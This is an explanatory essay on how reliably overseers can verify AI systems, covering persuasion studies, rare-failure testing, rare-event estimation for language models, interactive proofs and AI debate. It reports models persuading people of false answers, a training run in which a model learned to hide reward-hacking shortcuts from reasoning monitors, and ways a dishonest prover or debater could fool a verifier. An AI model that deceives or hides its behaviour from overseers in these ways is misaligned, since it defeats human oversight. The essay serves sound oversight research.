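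If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can double that with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

An incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (3/7), or 7 to 3. This is exactly enough to raise prior odds of 3 to 7 to even odds, and the prosecutor has no reason to supply more. The investigation doesn't help the judge, who decides correctly for 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants out of 100, because acquitting everyone without an investigation would also have been right 70 per cent of the time.

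Bayes' rule doesn't protect the judge, because it requires only that the judge's beliefs average to the prior. Here the judge's belief in guilt is 50 per cent in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, which averages to the prior of 30 per cent.

The judge could do better by committing to a stricter standard. If the prosecutor knew that the judge would convict only at odds of 9 to 1, the best investigation for the prosecutor would implicate only one in 21 innocent defendants. The judge would convict 33 per cent of defendants and reach the right verdict in 97 per cent of all cases. Similarly, a government could require much stronger evidence before approving a cipher, or choose the tests itself. If it lets the developer choose, it may get a truthful report of tests that most weak ciphers would pass.

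### Ignoring arguments one cannot judge

Scott Alexander proposes a blunter defence in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox account of ancient history and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He decided that his feeling of being convinced was useless in this field and that he would believe the professors.

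Alexander points out that this is good Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments are as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should stick with the prior. He thinks most people should do so nearly all the time, though he still trusts his own judgement outside fields notorious for misleading arguments. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them, since so many turn out to be wrong.

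This policy also blocks true arguments for surprising conclusions. Alexander concedes that only people who don't follow it can discover that some basic belief is wrong and persuade others to consider the possibility. The policy also depends on the experts being right. A law student studying the history of eugenics in the United States commented on the essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. Someone who deferred to the experts of the time would have agreed with them, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell* with a single dissent.

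Yudkowsky warns that people can use filtering as an excuse to ignore any evidence they dislike. Someone who knows a dispute well has probably heard the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to assume that an opponent's unwelcome fact has a rebuttal they haven't heard.

Alexander's policy seems right for an argument that an overseer can judge only by how convincing it feels. But even if the government ignores how convincing the developer's 50 pages are, it can still repeat the calculations in them. The policy would go too far if it also led the government to ignore the results of those calculations.

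### How often AI systems persuade people of false answers

Researchers can run experiments that count how often people accept right and wrong answers after reading or hearing an AI system's case. These counts can show how reliable an overseer's conviction is.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money if they succeeded. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

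In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. Some participants saw only the answer, some also saw an argument that it was correct, and some saw the answer with arguments for and against it.

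| Experiment and condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, human persuader | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Palod and colleagues, answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

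None of these conditions provides much more than one bit of evidence. In the quiz, some of that evidence came from what people already knew. People working alone chose the right answer 70.2 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed with a right suggestion 2.4 times as often as with a wrong one. Claude made people more likely to accept both kinds of suggestion, and the ratio fell to 1.9, so their agreement after the conversation was weaker evidence than their unaided choice would have been.

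Quiz takers became warier of Claude's wrong suggestions, accepting them about 1.6 percentage points less often with each question, while their acceptance of its right ones did not fall significantly. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became less likely to follow Claude afterwards. Liu and colleagues found no such change with human persuaders. The quiz takers could learn this way because they already knew some of the answers, but an overseer of a more capable system often won't know them.

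Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures are less clear than this conclusion, since the likelihood ratio rose slightly when participants saw an argument for the answer. But each condition had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. Showing arguments for and against the answer looks promising, but it gave participants only about half a bit of evidence.

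Restricting a persuader to true statements helps more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI system. An automated fact-checker rated 91 per cent of these theories as false. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it.

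In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. The fact-checker rated 5.9 per cent of its claims for the theories as clearly false, down from 22.8 per cent without the instruction. The remaining rise in belief probably came partly from those false claims and partly from selecting true facts that support a false conclusion, as with the coin tosses.

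Persuasive AI systems also tend to make many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across their experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that limiting how much an AI system could say reduced its persuasiveness to the level of human experts. Limiting length might therefore help an overseer by making a false case less persuasive and leaving fewer claims to check.

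Most of these participants were members of the public who had only a few minutes, and the models were older than today's. Expert reviewers with more time should do better, but they may face more capable systems and a sender who can search for the argument most likely to persuade them.

### Training as a search

Search can weaken evidence even if nobody intends to mislead the overseer. Training an AI model searches through a huge number of behaviours and reinforces the ones that score well. If the score includes the overseer's check, training favours any behaviour that passes the check, whether or not it fixes the problem the check was meant to detect.

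Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common, but features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

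An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought that the problem had more than halved. If the model never mentions a shortcut it hasn't taken, then at the start of training, reasoning that mentioned no shortcut would have been evidence of 1 ÷ 0.112, or about 9 to 1, that the model hadn't taken one. By the end, the strength of that evidence would have fallen to less than 3 to 1.

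In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although the evidence comes from a single small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Keeping a check out of training has the same advantage as picking a reviewer after the sender has submitted an argument, because the search can't directly optimise against the check or the reviewer. A check kept out of training offers less protection against a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

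## Testing for rare failures

An overseer learns most from a test that the system had no chance to train on and can't distinguish from ordinary use. Even then, the number of tests limits what the overseer can learn about rare failures. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials will usually pass all of 1,000 tests, so even a perfect score wouldn't rule out that failure rate.

### What a clean record shows

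If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n trials less than one time in 20. So n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A thousand such trials give a limit of 0.3 per cent. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent raises the limit to only 6.9/n, and a single failure among the n trials raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/n.

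The probability that the failure rate is below 3/n also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95 per cent. A clean run favours a system that never fails over one that fails with probability p by a likelihood ratio of about e^(pn) to 1. When p is 30/n, that is about 43 bits of evidence. When p is 3/n it is 4.3 bits, and when p is 0.01/n the ratio is only 1.01 to 1. Clean trials are therefore strong evidence against frequent failures but provide almost no evidence against failures much rarer than one in n.

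Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give a Bayesian version. Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, and the overseer starts out treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After a time t without a failure, the probability density of λ is t × e^(−λt). The program survives a further time s with probability e^(−λs), and averaging this over λ gives

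P(no failure for a further s) = t ÷ (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 99 per cent sure that it would survive the next year, the overseer would have to watch it run for 99 years without a failure.

Overseers usually know more than this prior assumes, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic. But with a better prior, nearly all of the overseer's final confidence has to come from the prior rather than from testing. In one of their examples, an observer tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million. That observer must have given it a 46 per cent chance before the test began.

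### Why a failure rate of one in a billion is out of reach

The 1993 paper responded to demands for extremely reliable software. The best-known demand came from civil aviation, which required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for some equipment. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Yet by the formula above, an overseer starting from ignorance would need to see a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without a failure to have an even chance that the next billion would also be free of failures.

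Littlewood and Strigini considered whether engineers could get the missing confidence in other ways, starting with debugging. After 40 failures, one command and control system had been tested for 22 times as long as the mean time between failures it had reached. After 130 failures, it had been tested for 70 times as long. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and showing that it hasn't takes another long test.

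A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the overseer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten products have met their reliability target, there is still an 8 per cent chance that the next one will not. This assumes that the new project is like the old ones and that we know the old ones met their target. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, knowing that would take an enormous amount of operating experience.

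Redundant versions of a program sometimes fail together from a common cause, and measuring how often this happens is as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system. A mathematical proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the real world.

Combining these sources still does not provide enough evidence. The method with ten successes gives the new product odds of 11 to 1. If a product that falls short would fail once in 100,000 hours, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure is evidence of only 1.01 to 1, which barely changes those odds. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers could justify somewhat stronger claims by combining evidence, but nothing close to the aviation requirement. They preferred to design systems that didn't need such reliable software.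 British nuclear guidelines, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

Butler and Finelli at NASA independently reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. By their calculation, a system that handles one input a month would need only about 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second.

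Butler and Finelli also explained why experiments can't establish that redundant versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that a given pair will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. An experimenter who ran both versions for a century would probably see no joint failure, which would look like support for independence.

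### When testing becomes cheap

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on the failure rates that can be established, and thought it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. They were responding to other researchers, who have sometimes cited the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can establish a failure rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. A protection system with a few lines of code allows much stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

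They also noted that computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Once such tests are practical, other doubts matter more. The test harness, the software that runs the tests, may not reproduce real conditions. The oracle, which decides whether each result is correct, may overlook some kinds of failure. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the oracle would miss the failure that matters, even a trillion clean tests cannot provide evidence stronger than 1,000 to 1 against that failure.

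Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had needed a failure probability of one in ten million per demand. Twenty years later, a proposed new British reactor needed one in a billion.

### Evidence that a system is perfect

Some engineers reply that this confidence should not come from testing. A very simple program might have no faults, and then it will never fail, however long it runs. If an overseer is 99 per cent sure that a program has no faults, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1 per cent. No feasible test could support that claim for a program with some unknown failure rate.

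Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, apply this idea to a complex system with a simple backup. Sizewell B's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Its backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults. Let pA be the probability that the main system fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the backup is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

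1. Either system can shut down the reactor, so a disaster requires both to fail.
2. A perfect backup never fails, so a disaster also requires the backup to be imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
4. Given pA and pB, learning that the backup is imperfect says nothing about whether the main system will fail on this particular demand.

The probability of disaster on each demand is therefore at most pA × pB. The two probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of the backup as a whole and does not vary with the input. The failure probabilities of two ordinary programs can't be multiplied this way, because the programs tend to fail on the same tricky inputs.

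The designers may still have misunderstood what both systems needed to do. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both, which makes the limit C + pA × pB. They think testing can support values of pA down to about one in 10,000, provided the oracle is correct. If pB, the chance that the backup is imperfect, is one in 1,000, the product is one in ten million. But British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a probability no lower than one in 100,000 for common-cause faults, and at that value C makes up 99 per cent of the total.

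Conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way of combining a belief in perfection with a test record. The overseer commits to a single number, say a 90 per cent prior probability that the program is perfect, and assumes the worst about the rest. After a clean test of length t, the worst case puts the other 10 per cent on a single failure rate λ. If λ were very high, the test would probably have exposed it, and if it were very low, it would rarely cause trouble later. The probability of a failure during a further time s is then

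0.1 × e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−λs)) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λt))

The largest value this can take, over all possible λ, gives the last column here:

| Further running time | Chance of a failure, starting from ignorance | Worst-case chance, with a 90% prior belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of t | 9% | 0.4% |
| t | 50% | 2.6% |
| 10 times t | 91% | 7.3% |
| 100 times t | 99% | 9.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 10% |

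The large improvement depends entirely on the 90 per cent prior belief that the program is perfect. Without any such belief, the method guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the program is bad and passed the test by luck. By the formula for track records, an overseer could justify 90 per cent with eight earlier programs that were all perfect, but nobody can observe that a program is perfect. Records of how often proofs turn out to be wrong would help, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting them.

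### A trillion clean trials

Language models are unlikely to be perfect, because they usually choose each word at random from a distribution that gives every word at least a tiny probability. Almost any harmful output could therefore appear eventually. A short program that blocks certain actions might be perfect, but an overseer of the model itself has to bound its failure rate.

Consider an AI system that takes a billion actions a day and must cause less than one disaster a year. It takes 365 billion actions in a year, so its failure rate must be below about 2.7 in a trillion. By the rule of three, the overseer needs

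3 × 365 billion ≈ 1.1 trillion

clean trials, or three years of the system's normal work. A million clean trials would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, which would still allow 3,000 disasters a day.

At a tenth of a cent each, 1.1 trillion trials would cost $1.1 billion, which a leading developer might be able to afford. But no team of people could read all the results, so an automated judge would have to check them for disasters. If the judge raised one false alarm per million trials, it would raise 1.1 million, and people would have to investigate each one, because even one real disaster would mean the record wasn't clean. If the judge couldn't recognise some kind of disaster, the record would look clean even if one of that kind had occurred.

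The trials must also resemble the system's real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Carroll (2026) of OpenAI argues that most evaluations cover too little, don't represent real use, and are generally recognisable as tests. Carroll instead takes the openings of past conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply. This gives useful estimates of how often the new model will misbehave after release, but it needs enough conversations for the misbehaviour to appear. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the method loses precision as events become rarer.

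### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from near misses to estimate the rate of a behaviour without waiting for it to happen. An ordinary test records whether a model's single response to each question was harmful. They instead estimate the probability p of a harmful response to each question, which is informative even if no harmful response appears. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest p in a much larger set of questions. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

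Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about making dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any question in a set of 90,000. 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text instead of all harmful answers. The method also assumes that people will later ask the same kinds of questions as in the test, and this assumption may fail if attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from a million tests to a trillion actions requires a factor of a million.

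Another approach, importance sampling, makes the behaviour more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces a certain output once in a million tries, and an altered version produces it half the time. Researchers sample from the altered version and give each occurrence a weight of 2 in a million, the ratio of its probabilities in the two versions. All other samples count as zero, so the average is about one in a million, the original model's rate, and a few dozen samples are enough to estimate it. With ordinary sampling, even an event with a probability of one in 100,000 may take about a million samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

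Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely. They can then estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the ordinary method. Their results also show that testing each request once can be misleading, because Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 tries. An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may also reveal little about another wording. Rewriting a request about spreading xenophobia, without changing its meaning, raised another model's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

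Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to favour the rare event. They tested this on events as rare as one in a billion. Measuring the probability of an event that rare to within 10 per cent would take about 100 billion ordinary samples. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient, including the cost of the retraining. To check their answers, they had to use small models and simple events, mainly the appearance of a particular word. They warn that the retrained model may produce the event in only some of the ways it can happen. The estimate is then likely to be too low, even though the samples look consistent.

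The main weakness of importance sampling as evidence of safety is that it has to find inputs that cause the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't need such inputs. It splits a model's internal activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines n samples of each into n² artificial samples.

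They tested both approaches on tiny language models, estimating how often random inputs would make a particular word the most likely output. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Recombining samples did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the assumption of independence mainly causes overestimates for rare events, which are safer than underestimates.

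For models whose internals are secret, Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They find the worst tenth of responses, then search among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and so on. Six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But their prompts are artificial strings of words, and they say that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs responses that can be graded by severity. A model that behaves normally until it sees a secret trigger may produce no near misses, which both this method and extrapolation rely on.

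These techniques could save an overseer many trials if someone can define the disaster and the search can reach it. If there is any chance that the method would miss the most important way for a disaster to happen, that chance caps the evidence the method can provide, as a faulty oracle would.

### Waymo's mileage

Testing works much better for common harms. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars up to June 2026. Waymo found that the cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If human drivers would have had even 100 injury crashes over that distance, seeing 18 for Waymo's cars would favour an 82 per cent lower rate over an equal one by more than 10^22 to 1, or about 74 bits. Chance is therefore not a serious explanation. Any remaining doubt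 is about whether the human drivers were comparable and about Waymo having done the analysis itself.

The same mileage gives much less evidence about deaths. Drivers in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles on their rate, about the human average. The mileage gives even less evidence about a disaster that could happen only once, such as a faulty update that made the whole fleet crash on the same day.

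Average mileage can also hide unusual situations. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

### Testing the overseer

An overseer's false-acceptance rate is also a failure rate, so the same arithmetic limits how well the overseer can know it. Suppose reviewers receive n claims that the test's organisers know to be false, and reject them all. If nobody knew anything about the reviewers' reliability beforehand, the probability that they will accept the next false claim is 1 ÷ (n + 2), by the formula for track records. Their acceptance of a new claim then has a likelihood ratio of at most n + 2. After 1,000 correct rejections, this limit is about 10 bits of evidence. Raising it to 30 bits would take about a billion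 correct rejections.

The false claims in the test must also be as hard to detect as the ones the reviewers will face. A government that wanted evidence of 1,000 to 1 from its cipher reviewers would need about 1,000 weak ciphers, each with a flaw known to the organisers but not the reviewers. If people had planted the flaws, the result might not apply to ciphers from a more capable AI system.

The organisers also have to know the right answers. Before December, their examples of sound cryptography would probably have included some of the systems in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses. They would have marked reviewers correct for approving those systems, so the test would have overstated the reviewers' reliability on the kind of flaw that the government most needs them to catch.

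Mathematics can sometimes bound the false-acceptance rate without any trials. The Rabin-Miller test's limit of a quarter per round comes from a theorem about all composite numbers, so it holds even if an adversary chose the number. To establish the limit, the overseer needs only a correct proof of the theorem and a computer that runs the test as written.

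## Proofs and debates supplied by a more capable system

Interactive proofs give an overseer the same kind of protection as the Rabin-Miller test, but for a far wider range of claims. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust, choosing questions that the prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can hand over the relabelling, and the verifier can check it line by line. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder. Two graphs with 100 points each have about 10^158 possible relabellings, so the prover can't list them all and show that each fails.

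In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a proof that takes only a short conversation. Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and two lines meet at every point. In each round:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
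3. The prover says which graph the verifier chose.
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim.

A relabelled hexagon is still in one piece, so the prover can always answer correctly here. Telling larger graphs apart may take far more computing power than the verifier has. But if the two graphs are isomorphic, every relabelled version is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover has to guess and can't be right more than half the time, however much computing power it has.

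The soundness error of a proof protocol is the greatest probability that a correctly working verifier accepts a false statement. In this protocol, it is 2^-k after k rounds. A true claim always passes, so k correct answers favor the claim by a likelihood ratio of 2^k, and each round supplies exactly one bit of evidence.

Searching for a persuasive argument doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the verifier tosses each coin after the prover has finished preparing. The prover could improve its chances only by restarting the protocol after each failure and hiding the failures from the overseer. Even then, 500 attempts would multiply its chance of success by at most 500, and nine more rounds would cancel that increase.

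### Claims about more cases than anyone could check

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle with an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about who can force a win in a board game.

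The proof turns claims about huge numbers of cases into arithmetic. In a small example, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. Adding it up over all four settings of x and y gives 3, the number of settings that make "x or y" true. Suppose the arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 100, so that it uses only the numbers 0 to 100, and a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4.

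1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover therefore has to send a false one whose values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The false formula gives 11 and the true one gives 6. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula could have matched the true one for at most one of the 101 possible choices.
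3. The prover now has to defend the value 11 with a formula in y. The verifier picks a random y and compares that formula with 5 + y − 5y, which it can calculate by itself.

A prover making a false claim escapes detection with a probability of at most 2 in 101. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 settings, but the same procedure takes only 100 rounds. If no variable appears to a higher power than 100, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near 2^61, the soundness error (the chance of accepting a false claim) is at most 100 × 100 ÷ 2^61, so acceptance provides about 48 bits of evidence.

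Shamir's theorem limits the verifier's work but not the prover's. An honest prover may have to go through all 10^30 settings to find the right formulas, which even a system much more capable than its overseer could not do.

### Mistakes by the verifier

Soundness error describes a verifier that works correctly. In the graph protocol, a prover that can predict the coin tosses will pass every round. Most computers get their coin tosses from a pseudorandom generator, so a prover that knew of a weakness in the generator might be able to do this. If f is the probability of a fault that lets every false answer through, the verifier's false-acceptance rate after k rounds is about

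2^-k + f

The second term is an error floor, like the memory fault in the test for primes. With f at 1 in 10,000:

| Rounds | Soundness error | False-acceptance rate | Bits of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 929 | 9.9 |
| 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 1 in 6,210 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 9,906 | 13.3 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 |

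Together, the rounds after the 14th add only about 0.7 bits of evidence. An overseer who needs more evidence would do better to lower f, for example by tossing real coins.

### Debate between AI systems

Both protocols described so far apply only to claims about exact mathematical objects. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version for claims in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which one won. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

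They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory. A polynomial-time judge who reads one finished argument can settle questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Suppose the claim is that White can force a win from some chess position. Nobody could read every line of play. But if one debater plays White's best moves and the other plays Black's, the judge only has to look at the final position.

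Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debate what a photograph shows while the judge can't see it. The debaters can talk and draw rectangles, and each may reveal one pixel per game. A debater who lies about a region risks the opponent revealing a pixel there.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a weak image classifier as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six pixels. When an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels between them, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The liar had to commit to one false answer at the start, which they call crucial because a liar who can change the lie during the game does much better.

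### Checking one step of a long calculation

The complexity result assumes debaters who play perfectly, which no real system could do on the hardest questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) deals with claims about the result of a calculation that the debaters can carry out. Debater A writes down every step. If the result is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and debater B finds one by repeating the calculation and comparing the steps. The judge checks only the step that B points to. Each debater does little more work than the calculation requires.

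*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits such a judge has to read. The paper represents the calculation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Debater A writes down the output of every gate, and debater B names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with S gates, the judge reads log2(S) bits to learn which gate B means, plus three more for that gate's output and two inputs. With a billion gates this comes to about 33 bits, which a person could read in a few seconds even at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister found for human behaviour.

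If n input bits can affect the answer, the judge must read at least about log₂ n of them. This is because a judge who reads m bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^m different positions across all possible inputs. For a billion input bits, the minimum is about 30. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that efficient debate can settle, because the debaters can also argue about the judge's calculation.

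These results assume that the judge reads perfectly. A debate can leave the judge very little to read, but misreading even one bit can reverse the verdict. A judge who misreads 1 per cent of bits has a 28 per cent chance of getting at least one of the 33 wrong. Reading each bit three times and taking the majority reduces this chance to about 1 per cent, if the errors are independent.

Checking takes much more work when the steps depend on human judgement. In the protocol for this case, as Holland and colleagues describe it, debater A states how likely a human judge would be to answer "yes" at each step, and B can challenge one of these figures. The judge then collects fresh human answers to check A's figure. Even when small errors in the steps cause equally small errors in the conclusion, the formula requires about 20 million answers to settle one challenge, because the judge has to detect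 an error of 1 in 600. A better analysis might greatly reduce this number, but the theory doesn't yet describe a debate that a human panel could judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination works because both debaters can carry out the same calculation. In a more open debate, debater A chooses how to break up the question and may do so in a way that hides a mistake from everyone. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, using prime numbers as an example.

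Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. B knows from the Rabin-Miller test that A is wrong, but the test doesn't give the factors. A divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, but neither debater can tell which, so B has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it out. A judge could run the Rabin-Miller test here and ignore the debate, but many questions have no comparable test.

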